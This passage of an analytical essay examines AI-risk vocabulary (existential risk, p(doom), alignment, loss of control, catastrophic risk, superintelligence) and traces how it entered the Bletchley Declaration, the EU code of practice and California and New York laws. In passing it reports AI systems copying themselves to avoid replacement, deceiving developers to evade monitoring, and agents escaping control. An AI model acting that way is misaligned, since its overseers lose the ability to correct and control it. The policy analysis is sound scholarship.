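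Even in the first case, Anna and Ben may have more to resolve. Anna might say that a 1% chance of extinction is too small to call a "risk". Chalmers advises repeating the test on any new word that causes trouble, so they would drop "risk" too and ask how large a chance of extinction must be before society should pay to reduce it. That is a question about values, which their original answers of yes and no had hidden.

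Unclear concepts can also hide a disagreement. Chalmers calls this merely verbal agreement. If Anna thought extinction more likely, she and Ben might both say that AI is an existential risk and sign the same petition. They would discover their disagreement only when drafting a law, because she would want controls on the tools for making pathogens and he would want limits on automated decisions in government.

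Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. For example, whether a community calls an act "torture" or "terrorism" affects how people judge it. The word "existential" has some of the same effect, since it puts a danger in the same class as nuclear war. Ben may have good reason to argue for the word, but he should know that he is then arguing about how much attention his worry deserves.

### Five distinctions and the mistakes they prevent

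Terms for the worst outcomes cause the most obvious confusion. Existential risk, in Bostrom's broad sense, covers both extinction and permanent damage to humanity's future, but a catastrophe may kill millions and still leave survivors who rebuild. If someone used AI to help create a pandemic that killed 50 million people, that would be a catastrophe, but it would not show that extinction was likely.

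Surveys can combine these outcomes in one question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Katja Grace's group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half said 5% or more. Anna and Ben could both have answered 5% with different events in mind, so the result is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the doomers' point of view.

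The same problem affects "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. A range this wide must include real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much until they each say what they count as doom.

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" lead people to make a different mistake, assuming that several features of a risk always go together. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) separated four: whether the risk comes from present or future capabilities, whether its effects come soon or late, how certain it is, and how extreme it is. Biased hiring software involves present technology, immediate effects and good evidence. An AI-assisted pandemic might also happen soon, but it is much less certain and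 far more extreme. Calling it "long-term" makes it sound as if it can wait.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that the labels get even the timing wrong. Bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may do serious harm within a decade, if they have not already. The labels can also insult people. "Short-term" can imply that someone is short-sighted, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest based on a biased system has nothing to do with the safety of the person arrested. The labels also go out of date as the technology changes.

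Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve one terrible moment. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, described a catastrophe as a "single decisive event". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts this with an accumulative route, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, fabricated news might leave voters unable to agree on basic facts, governments might come to depend on a few automated suppliers, and a cyberattack might then cut off power for months. A society might survive any one of these but not all three together.

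People who look only for a single event that would kill everyone will overlook the possibility that accumulated harm could be existential. But calling every present harm existential is also a mistake, because the accumulated damage would have to be permanent as well as large. Ord uses "catastrophe" in a way that excludes accumulated harm, so part of his disagreement with Kasirzadeh is about the word, though how likely such a build-up is remains a substantive question.

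The debate also needs to distinguish between causes of harm. In misuse, somebody uses AI to do harm. In accidents, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* explains, systems behave in ways nobody intended. That essay draws on Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology causes harm by changing people's incentives, even though nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. For example, railways before 1914 worked as designed, but they gave generals a reason to move first by making rapid mobilisation possible. Access controls can stop misuse and testing can catch accidents, but neither helps much if every company cuts its precautions because it expects its rivals to do so.

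One popular argument against worrying about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field) leaves out structural causes. According to this argument, AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, so society should work on those failings instead. Swoboda and colleagues reply that unconnected researchers could each act sensibly and still create a serious danger together. A defender could call the researchers' lack of coordination a failing too, but then every harm from any technology comes from human failings, and the argument gives no guidance on what to do.

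Even "accident" means different things in these schemes. If accidents are defined as unintended behaviour, they include an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, but Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse and put wrong goals in a separate category. Two people comparing accident risks should check which scheme each is using.

Films have taught people to confuse capability, goals and consciousness. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many movies. The usual argument that an AI might escape control has three premises, all about a system's capability and goals rather than consciousness: people will fail to specify exactly what they want, almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, and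 a sufficiently capable system could resist correction.

A capable AI system can be dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who easily got an AI system for designing medicines to produce thousands of potential chemical weapons. Consciousness matters more to whether people could wrong an AI than to whether the AI is dangerous. In Field's survey, 57% of respondents agreed that some present or future AIs may have a welfare people should care about. Respondents seem to have kept this issue separate from danger, since their answers on the two had little connection.

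### Unlikely but worth guarding against

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that "it is unlikely" is often not a reason to stop discussing a risk, though it can sound like one. The worse a failure would be, he argues, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, although its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that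 threatens the species.

The expected number of deaths from a disaster depends heavily on the stakes, because it is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. NASA's target gives 0.00007 expected deaths per launch, while the aviation figure, applied to eight billion people, gives 800.

Price concludes that the two sides of the debate have different burdens of proof. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms so that they miss very few heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict very few innocent ones. Putting extinction on the agenda therefore requires only a modest case, but dismissing it requires a very strong one. Price criticises the journal Nature for a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks its editors could not have had the expertise to justify the certainty that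 such a dismissal requires.

One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand attention for any fantasy by making the imagined disaster big enough. Price considers the objection reasonable, but answers that people must rely on experts to judge which claims are credible. He adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those figures often come from surveys and personal guesses, with the ambiguity described above, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to justify dismissing the risk. If the 5% from the AI Impacts survey were a hundred times too high, the chance would still be one in 2,000, or 5,000 times the aviation figure.

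The rule identifies which dangers deserve serious study, but it does not determine which precautions to take. Precautions can also do harm. Slowing AI, for instance, might delay medicines that would save lives. Taking a precaution also does not mean predicting the danger will occur. A family that insures its house does not expect a fire, and officials can prepare for a loss of control that they think will probably never happen.

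### How common the confusion is

Loose language is easy to find on both sides of the debate. Swoboda and colleagues note that Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, does not clearly separate lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. At the AI Safety Summit in 2023, Aidan Gomez, another critic, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. On the other side, Yoshua Bengio appears to have used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Scholars also use loose language. The *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)* to a literature review describe a rule for excluding texts that list AI risks without discussing what a risk is.

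Muddled terms can weaken whole arguments. According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues examined whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone, and they found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect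 if the argument were right.

The argument depends on "near-term" and "long-term" risks competing for a fixed amount of attention. They sometimes do compete. Swoboda and colleagues accept, for example, that removing bias from training data might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. But we cannot tell from the labels alone how often the two compete.

Another popular argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can hurt them. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building one, and in 2016 Eric Schmidt of Google asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Schmidt has since become more worried, mainly about misuse. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could probably get around such safeguards, because by definition it would plan and persuade better than any human. This reply relies heavily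 on the definition. A machine that can outwit everyone can outwit anyone trying to turn it off, but whether anyone will build such a machine is an empirical question.

Their analysis is limited as evidence. It assesses only arguments against existential risk, and it reconstructs them from interviews and articles, so the critics might not recognise every premise as their own. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. One-sidedness is less of a concern with the examples of loose language, since they come from both camps.

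Field surveyed experts on how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through a safety fellowship. The table omits the term "machine learning algorithms", which everybody knew.

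| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
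| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how neighbouring variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |

Only 21% of the sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, even though the idea is central to the argument that AI could escape control. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) But people can know an idea without knowing its name. Many of the 43% who did not know "empirical risk minimization" probably do it when they train models. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though far fewer knew the term for the reasoning behind that claim.

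Field found that beliefs tended to form two clusters: AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, and future AI as an agent that might resist. Some of this disagreement may arise because people mean different things by "AI". One respondent objected that language models have no motivations of their own, while another complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. Both could be right, since the first is talking about present systems and the second about future ones.

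Familiarity was also linked to concern. The better respondents knew "instrumental convergence", the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference looks greater for "scalable oversight". Among those who knew the term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term, so 15% of them is about four people.

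Field's data do not show that learning the concepts makes experts worry, although *The Economics of p(doom)* says that disagreement "follows partly" from differences in exposure to safety ideas. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may have come first. A person's job could also explain both their concern and their familiarity with the concepts. Safety researchers know the terms because they use them at work, and they were much less likely than academics to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27. There were about ten of them at most, but in a sample this small they could account for much of the correlation. Field also reports that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and the same causal reasoning would imply that studying machine learning reduces concern.

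Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to find causes. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also argued for conclusions rather than teaching concepts. A better test would randomly assign some experts to learn the definitions, without any argument, and measure whether they reason more consistently as well as whether they worry more.

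Self-selection is another problem, because experts interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that they do not seem concerned about an existential threat. Both results can be true, because a person may agree that a danger deserves attention and still worry more about something else.

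### When vagueness is useful

People keep disputing what some words mean, however carefully they define them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that concepts such as democracy, art and social justice are "essentially contested". Each expresses approval of something with several parts, and people disagree about which parts matter most. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still dispute whether it is a democracy.

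The broad sense of "existential risk" is contested because it depends on what humanity's potential is. If machines ran a peaceful and prosperous world in which people had no say, some would call it a permanent loss of that potential, and others would call it a success. Numbered definitions would make it clear that they disagree about what makes a future good, but neither the definitions nor more evidence about AI would settle the dispute. "Loss of control" is less contested because whether operators can stop a system is mostly a factual question, even if people disagree about how much control to keep.

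A more practical objection is that clarity can break up useful alliances. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this approach for AI policy. People worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction could jointly support audits of algorithms or limits on military AI without first settling whose worry matters more. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies and that both doubt technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways of dealing with the tension between the camps: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging.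 An incompletely theorized agreement could support either of the last two.

Partners who support the same audit for different reasons agree about something real. Their agreement would be merely verbal, in Chalmers's sense, if one expected auditors to check hiring software for bias and the other expected them to test large models for dangerous abilities. They would then agree only on the word "audit", and would disagree as soon as somebody had to write the budget.

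Clarity therefore helps most when somebody has to apply a term to a case. A company that promises to stop training after a "loss of control" must know what would count as one, and so must an investigator, a pollster or a legislator drafting a statute. Being exact about the reasons for a rule is less urgent and can do damage. If allies have to say whether they support a rule because they worry about bias or about extinction, some may leave rather than appear to endorse the other cause, even though they all support the same rule.

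Clarifying a term may also split a coalition by showing that its members want different things. That is a drawback, particularly if a vote is close, but vague wording often only delays the split until officials have to carry out the policy. The "pacing" that Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed in September 2026 can mean anything from a few weeks of extra testing to a halt lasting years. That range made the word easy for rivals to endorse but left unclear what any of them would do.

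## Whether early work on concepts reached law and policy

A word such as "pacing" can stay vague until somebody has to write a rule. A small research community worked on the concepts of AI risk for about two decades before the public took an interest, and by 2026 legislators and officials had written several rules on the subject. Comparing the research with the rules can show whether the concepts reached the people who wrote the rules.

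Shared words such as "control" and "catastrophic" are weak evidence that AI safety research influenced a law or policy, because a legislator could use either without having heard of the research. Better evidence includes an unusual phrase that appears in several documents, a footnote citing the research, or a drafter who used to be a researcher.

### Alignment: from interests to intent

By 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, were calling an AI system "aligned" if it reliably pursued goals that served human interests. Stuart Russell was writing about "value alignment" at about the same time. AI companies later used a narrower definition. When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new alignment team at OpenAI in July 2023, they asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people "follow human intent". The two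 definitions can conflict, because a system that obeys a terrorist follows a human's intent but does not serve human interests.

The narrower version of alignment, as alignment with human intent, reached governments. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It attributes substantial risks from the most advanced models to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Intent" suits this sentence better than "interests" would, because it separates misuse, where a model obeys a bad user, from control problems, where a model doesn't do what people meant. If alignment meant serving human interests, obeying a terrorist would be both misuse and a control problem.

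EU lawmakers used the same 14 words in the AI Act, which they adopted the following year. The European Commission's *Recital 110* attributes them only to "international approaches". Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at such an awkward phrase independently, so this is the clearest case of copying in the record. It is much weaker evidence that anyone in Brussels had thought about whose intent matters (the user's, the developer's or society's). Recitals explain a law and do not impose duties, so the drafters did not have to settle that question.

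Researchers were close to the British officials who prepared the summit. In September 2023 the government's Frontier AI Taskforce put Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board, along with Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. The phrase could have reached officials through them, but their appointments don't show that either man proposed it, and diplomats from many countries had to accept the wording.

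California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) kept the idea of misalignment, but its definitions never mention alignment. The bill, which became law in September 2025, requires companies that train the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis provided to legislators, explains misalignment at some length. It cites Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* for the example of an AI system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and catching fire, and it compares the problem to the enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The bill's definitions describe what a model does, such as evading control, rather than whether its goals match anyone's intent. This was probably a sensible trade-off, since an investigator can more easily establish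 that a model evaded control than what goal it was pursuing.

### Loss of control: named more often than defined

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote about the "control problem", meaning how the makers of a superintelligence could keep it from acting against them. The open letter of March 2023 asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization", and a British government discussion paper published a week before the summit used "loss of control" as a heading.

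The declaration itself refers only to "issues of control" and, though it mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm", never uses the word "existential". In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI risk write, one reader noted that the text does not mention AI takeover or extinction and graded the wording "maybe B+". Delegates had discussed the stronger idea. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "rogue AI" as one of four risk categories at the summit, though the view at the summit was that current systems are "relatively easily controlled". The milder phrase was probably needed to get so many governments, including China's, to sign.

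The full term returned in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among its possible sources. Of all the official texts, this one uses the term most nearly as researchers do.

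The concept arrived intact, without any legislator having to read a technical paper, because researchers wrote the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald as the chairs who drafted it, with six vice-chairs. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission nine months earlier. One vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute while advising the British science secretary.

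California's legislators named loss of control without defining it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, opens with findings that include concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control as an example. Both categories also appear in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and the Assembly committee summarises, so they probably came from there. The law also lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way a catastrophe might happen. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had used a similar phrase, "the evasion of human control or oversight".

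The word "evading" leaves out half of the researchers' concept, passive loss of control, because a model isn't evading anyone when people willingly hand decisions over to it. Officials had heard of the passive kind. According to CSIS, delegates at Bletchley Park resolved to define which decisions people should not hand to AI. A House of Lords Library briefing reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, "active loss of control" will become a significant risk, and the word "active" implies that there is also a passive kind.

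SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. One kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 does not qualify on the published facts, however one defines loss of control, because nobody is known to have been hurt. It might fall under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. But that category excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and it is debatable whether a hacking test is designed to elicit deception.

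Lawmakers left this gap deliberately. According to the Assembly committee, they limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm in order to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, a developer may have no duty to report a warning shot, the kind of failure officials could learn from with the least harm.

New York took the terms of its frontier AI law from California, although its legislature had first passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Governor Kathy Hochul's proposed amendments as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)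 finds that it closely tracks the Californian law.

The copy is not exact. California's finding gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk, but the matching sentence in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives no examples. The New York act mentions loss of control only in its list of reportable incidents, again without defining it. New York is stricter in one respect, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research note that a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also deals with loss of control.

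### How many people make a catastrophe

The meaning of "catastrophic risk" changed most on its way into law. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested a rough scale on which a disaster that killed 10 million people would count as a global catastrophe and one that killed 10,000 would not. They left the range between open. State legislators needed an exact number and chose one far below that range.

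| Text | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | 10 million killed | $10 trillion |
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, before its amendment | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

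The figures for the earlier version of SB 53 come from a previous analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The figures for the first RAISE Act come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which mentions only deaths, although the act also counted serious injuries.

Bostrom and Ćirković's casualty threshold for a catastrophe is 200,000 times as high as California's. A "catastrophic risk" in a company's safety report can therefore refer to something like a bad train crash. Even lawyers and officials shorten California's definition carelessly. Davis Wright Tremaine and the committee's synopsis both refer to 50 deaths, although 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet it.

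The definition also requires that the harm come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law excludes harm from information that was already public. It also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", so a developer does not have to plan for every conceivable disaster.

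The definition leaves out two distinctions that researchers had drawn. It does not separate recoverable disasters from permanent ones, and the words "single incident" exclude the build-up of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes, even if the eventual damage were far greater. A legislator might answer that a reporting rule needs an event with a date, and that other laws can deal with slow damage. Every text kept the distinction between misuse and loss of control.

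The committee offers no calculation behind 100 or 50. The threshold fell from 100 to 50, which widened the law, while lawmakers were narrowing other parts of the bill to satisfy opponents, so the change looks like the product of bargaining. The committee does give a principle for the kinds of harm, quoting an advisory group's recommendation to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom had convened that group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law.

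Advocates and companies also helped bring the term into law. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the legislature was partly turning existing practice into a legal duty. Some of the early community's ideas had therefore entered company policy before they reached a statute.

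### "Superintelligence" loses its meaning

The history of "superintelligence" shows that a careful definition may not last. CSIS quotes Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement described systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is at least as demanding as Bostrom's wording. The House of Lords Library defines superintelligent AI in much the same way and calls it hypothetical. The meaning had been fairly stable for more than two decades among those who wrote carefully about it.

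By September 2026 the US administration was using "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. It called its new talks with Beijing a "super intelligence" dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A few days later President Trump and six technology companies titled their voluntary safety principles the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), concerns internal controls and outside auditors at companies that already sell AI. Signing it doesn't require believing in a machine that outperforms all humans.

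A ban on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would not affect today's chatbots, but a ban in the administration's sense would cover the main products of the companies that signed the accord. Someone who hears about the accord and then about Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence could easily think he wants to outlaw ChatGPT. If a pollster asks about such a ban without defining the term, some respondents will have Bostrom's sense in mind and others the administration's.

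"Loss of control" may have kept a more precise meaning than "superintelligence" because of how each term entered official use. People who knew the research wrote "loss of control" into the EU code, which companies have to apply. "Superintelligence" became official through titles and speeches, after companies had begun to use it as a brand (Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025), and no one has to decide whether a given system qualifies. One term is not enough to prove this explanation, but it fits the pattern that definitions stay precise when someone has to act on them.

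### Vocabulary and decisions

Researchers' concepts did reach law, so at least some of the distinctions passed from the people who drew them to the people who later argue about AI risk, which is the second link of the chain. It is less certain that people used the distinctions well. In discussing loss of control, the Assembly committee repeats the story of GPT-4 hiring a human and, like Harari on television, leaves out the researchers' instructions. It also reports that a model facing replacement copied itself, "suggesting a goal of self-preservation", without mentioning that the model had been told to pursue a goal at all costs. The committee does warn that all this happened in research settings and that experts disagree about the risk. Still, legislators got the term and the alarming examples without the details needed to weigh them.

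It remains unproven that work on concepts leads to better decisions, and California's two bills give a reason to doubt it. Both were based on much the same view of the danger, but SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take safety measures before training, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it targeted models by size regardless of how they were used, and because he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objections concerned costs, evidence and the scope of the law, so a sharper definition of catastrophe would probably not have changed his mind.

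A fair test of the early research would compare these laws with the ones legislators would have written without it, which nobody can observe. Legislators might have done as well by borrowing from the rules for aviation or chemical plants, or worse by writing a law about killer robots. The most likely benefit is speed, because drafters had usable categories within months of the first public alarm in 2023.

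Early vocabulary can also become too hard to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must comply. The required review does not cover the terms for what could go wrong, "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control", and the second of these has no definition in the law.

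### Whether the terms narrowed the agenda

Some critics agree that the early community influenced policy, but object to that influence. CSIS reports that many civil society groups saw the Bletchley summit's narrow scope as a takeover of AI safety by corporate interests, and that most of the groups in town met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking at the US embassy, asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

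The EU code is the best evidence for this criticism, because its drafters were presented with both kinds of risk. Recital 110 names harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy alongside misuse and control. The second draft of the code put loss of oversight in the upper of two risk tiers and fundamental rights among "additional risks for consideration". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft's selected risks included neither discrimination nor privacy. Civil society groups argued in a joint letter, also published by CDT (2025), that listing loss of control while omitting these harms could mislead companies about what their models might do.

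The drafters could argue in their defence that discrimination usually happens when somebody uses a model for a purpose such as hiring, which the AI Act covers with separate rules. The letter rejects this, arguing that companies must assess every systemic risk whatever duties the law places on others. The final code partly meets the objection, since CSET notes that companies should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But the critics are still largely right about the code, because a company must always assess loss of control but only has to address discrimination after identifying it as a risk.

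Their case is weaker for policy as a whole. California legislated on deepfakes before it legislated on catastrophic risk, and the Bletchley Declaration itself mentions fairness, bias and privacy. The early community also wasn't solely responsible for the code's list, since weapons and cyberattacks would have worried security officials anyway.

In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts many small developers' models, fears that the list of four risks will shut out smaller developers and researchers. It considers cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four. Testers can check whether a model finds flaws in software, but the most systematic review of the evidence on loss of control still found the test settings artificial. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and measure quite different things when they test for loss of control.

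## How first framings and party loyalties shape the discussion

The EU code and the American statutes put some dangers first and left others out, but few citizens will read them. Most people meet AI risk in a headline, a film, a campaign advertisement or a friend's remark. Each of these frames the issue by making some aspects stand out more than others. The first framing could have an advantage over later ones because people may hold on to the first opinion they form, come to treat the issue as a sign of party loyalty, and keep relying on early claims that turn out to be false. If any of this is right, conceptual work is more useful before a discussion starts than afterwards.

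### When a first frame lasts

In 2010 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments on whether early frames continue to influence people's opinions. One concerned the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. Participants read statements that presented the law either as protection against terrorism or as a threat to civil liberties. Some read both kinds together, while others read one kind and then the opposing kind some days later.

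When people saw opposing frames together, the frames cancelled each other out. Most people who saw them days apart moved towards the more recent frame, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The start of a debate therefore influenced most people less than its latest stage.

The exceptions depended on how people read the statements. Chong and Druckman asked some participants how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, which led them to form an opinion as they read. Others judged the style of the wording, which distracted them from the merits of the arguments. Participants who had evaluated the arguments mostly kept their first opinion after reading the opposing frame, while those who had focused on style sided with whichever frame they read last.

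This complicates the idea that early deliberation improves a debate, because thinking hard about a message makes the resulting opinion last whether or not the message was fair. A citizen who carefully weighs a one-sided account of AI risk may be harder to persuade later than someone who skimmed it. Early deliberation should therefore help most when people hear competing accounts at the same time, since neither account then has the advantage of coming first.

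Experiments like these also expose people to a frame only briefly, whereas films have repeated the killer-robot frame for decades. Repetition can make a frame last for a generation when it would fade after one exposure. In an Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a Minnesota truck driver says his main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own, but he also brings up *The Terminator* (1984) and says that people relate to it.

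### How balanced information can divide people

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues studied public attitudes toward nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, when most people had no opinion on it. Polls had shown that the few Americans who knew about it mostly thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and some observers expected support to grow as knowledge spread.

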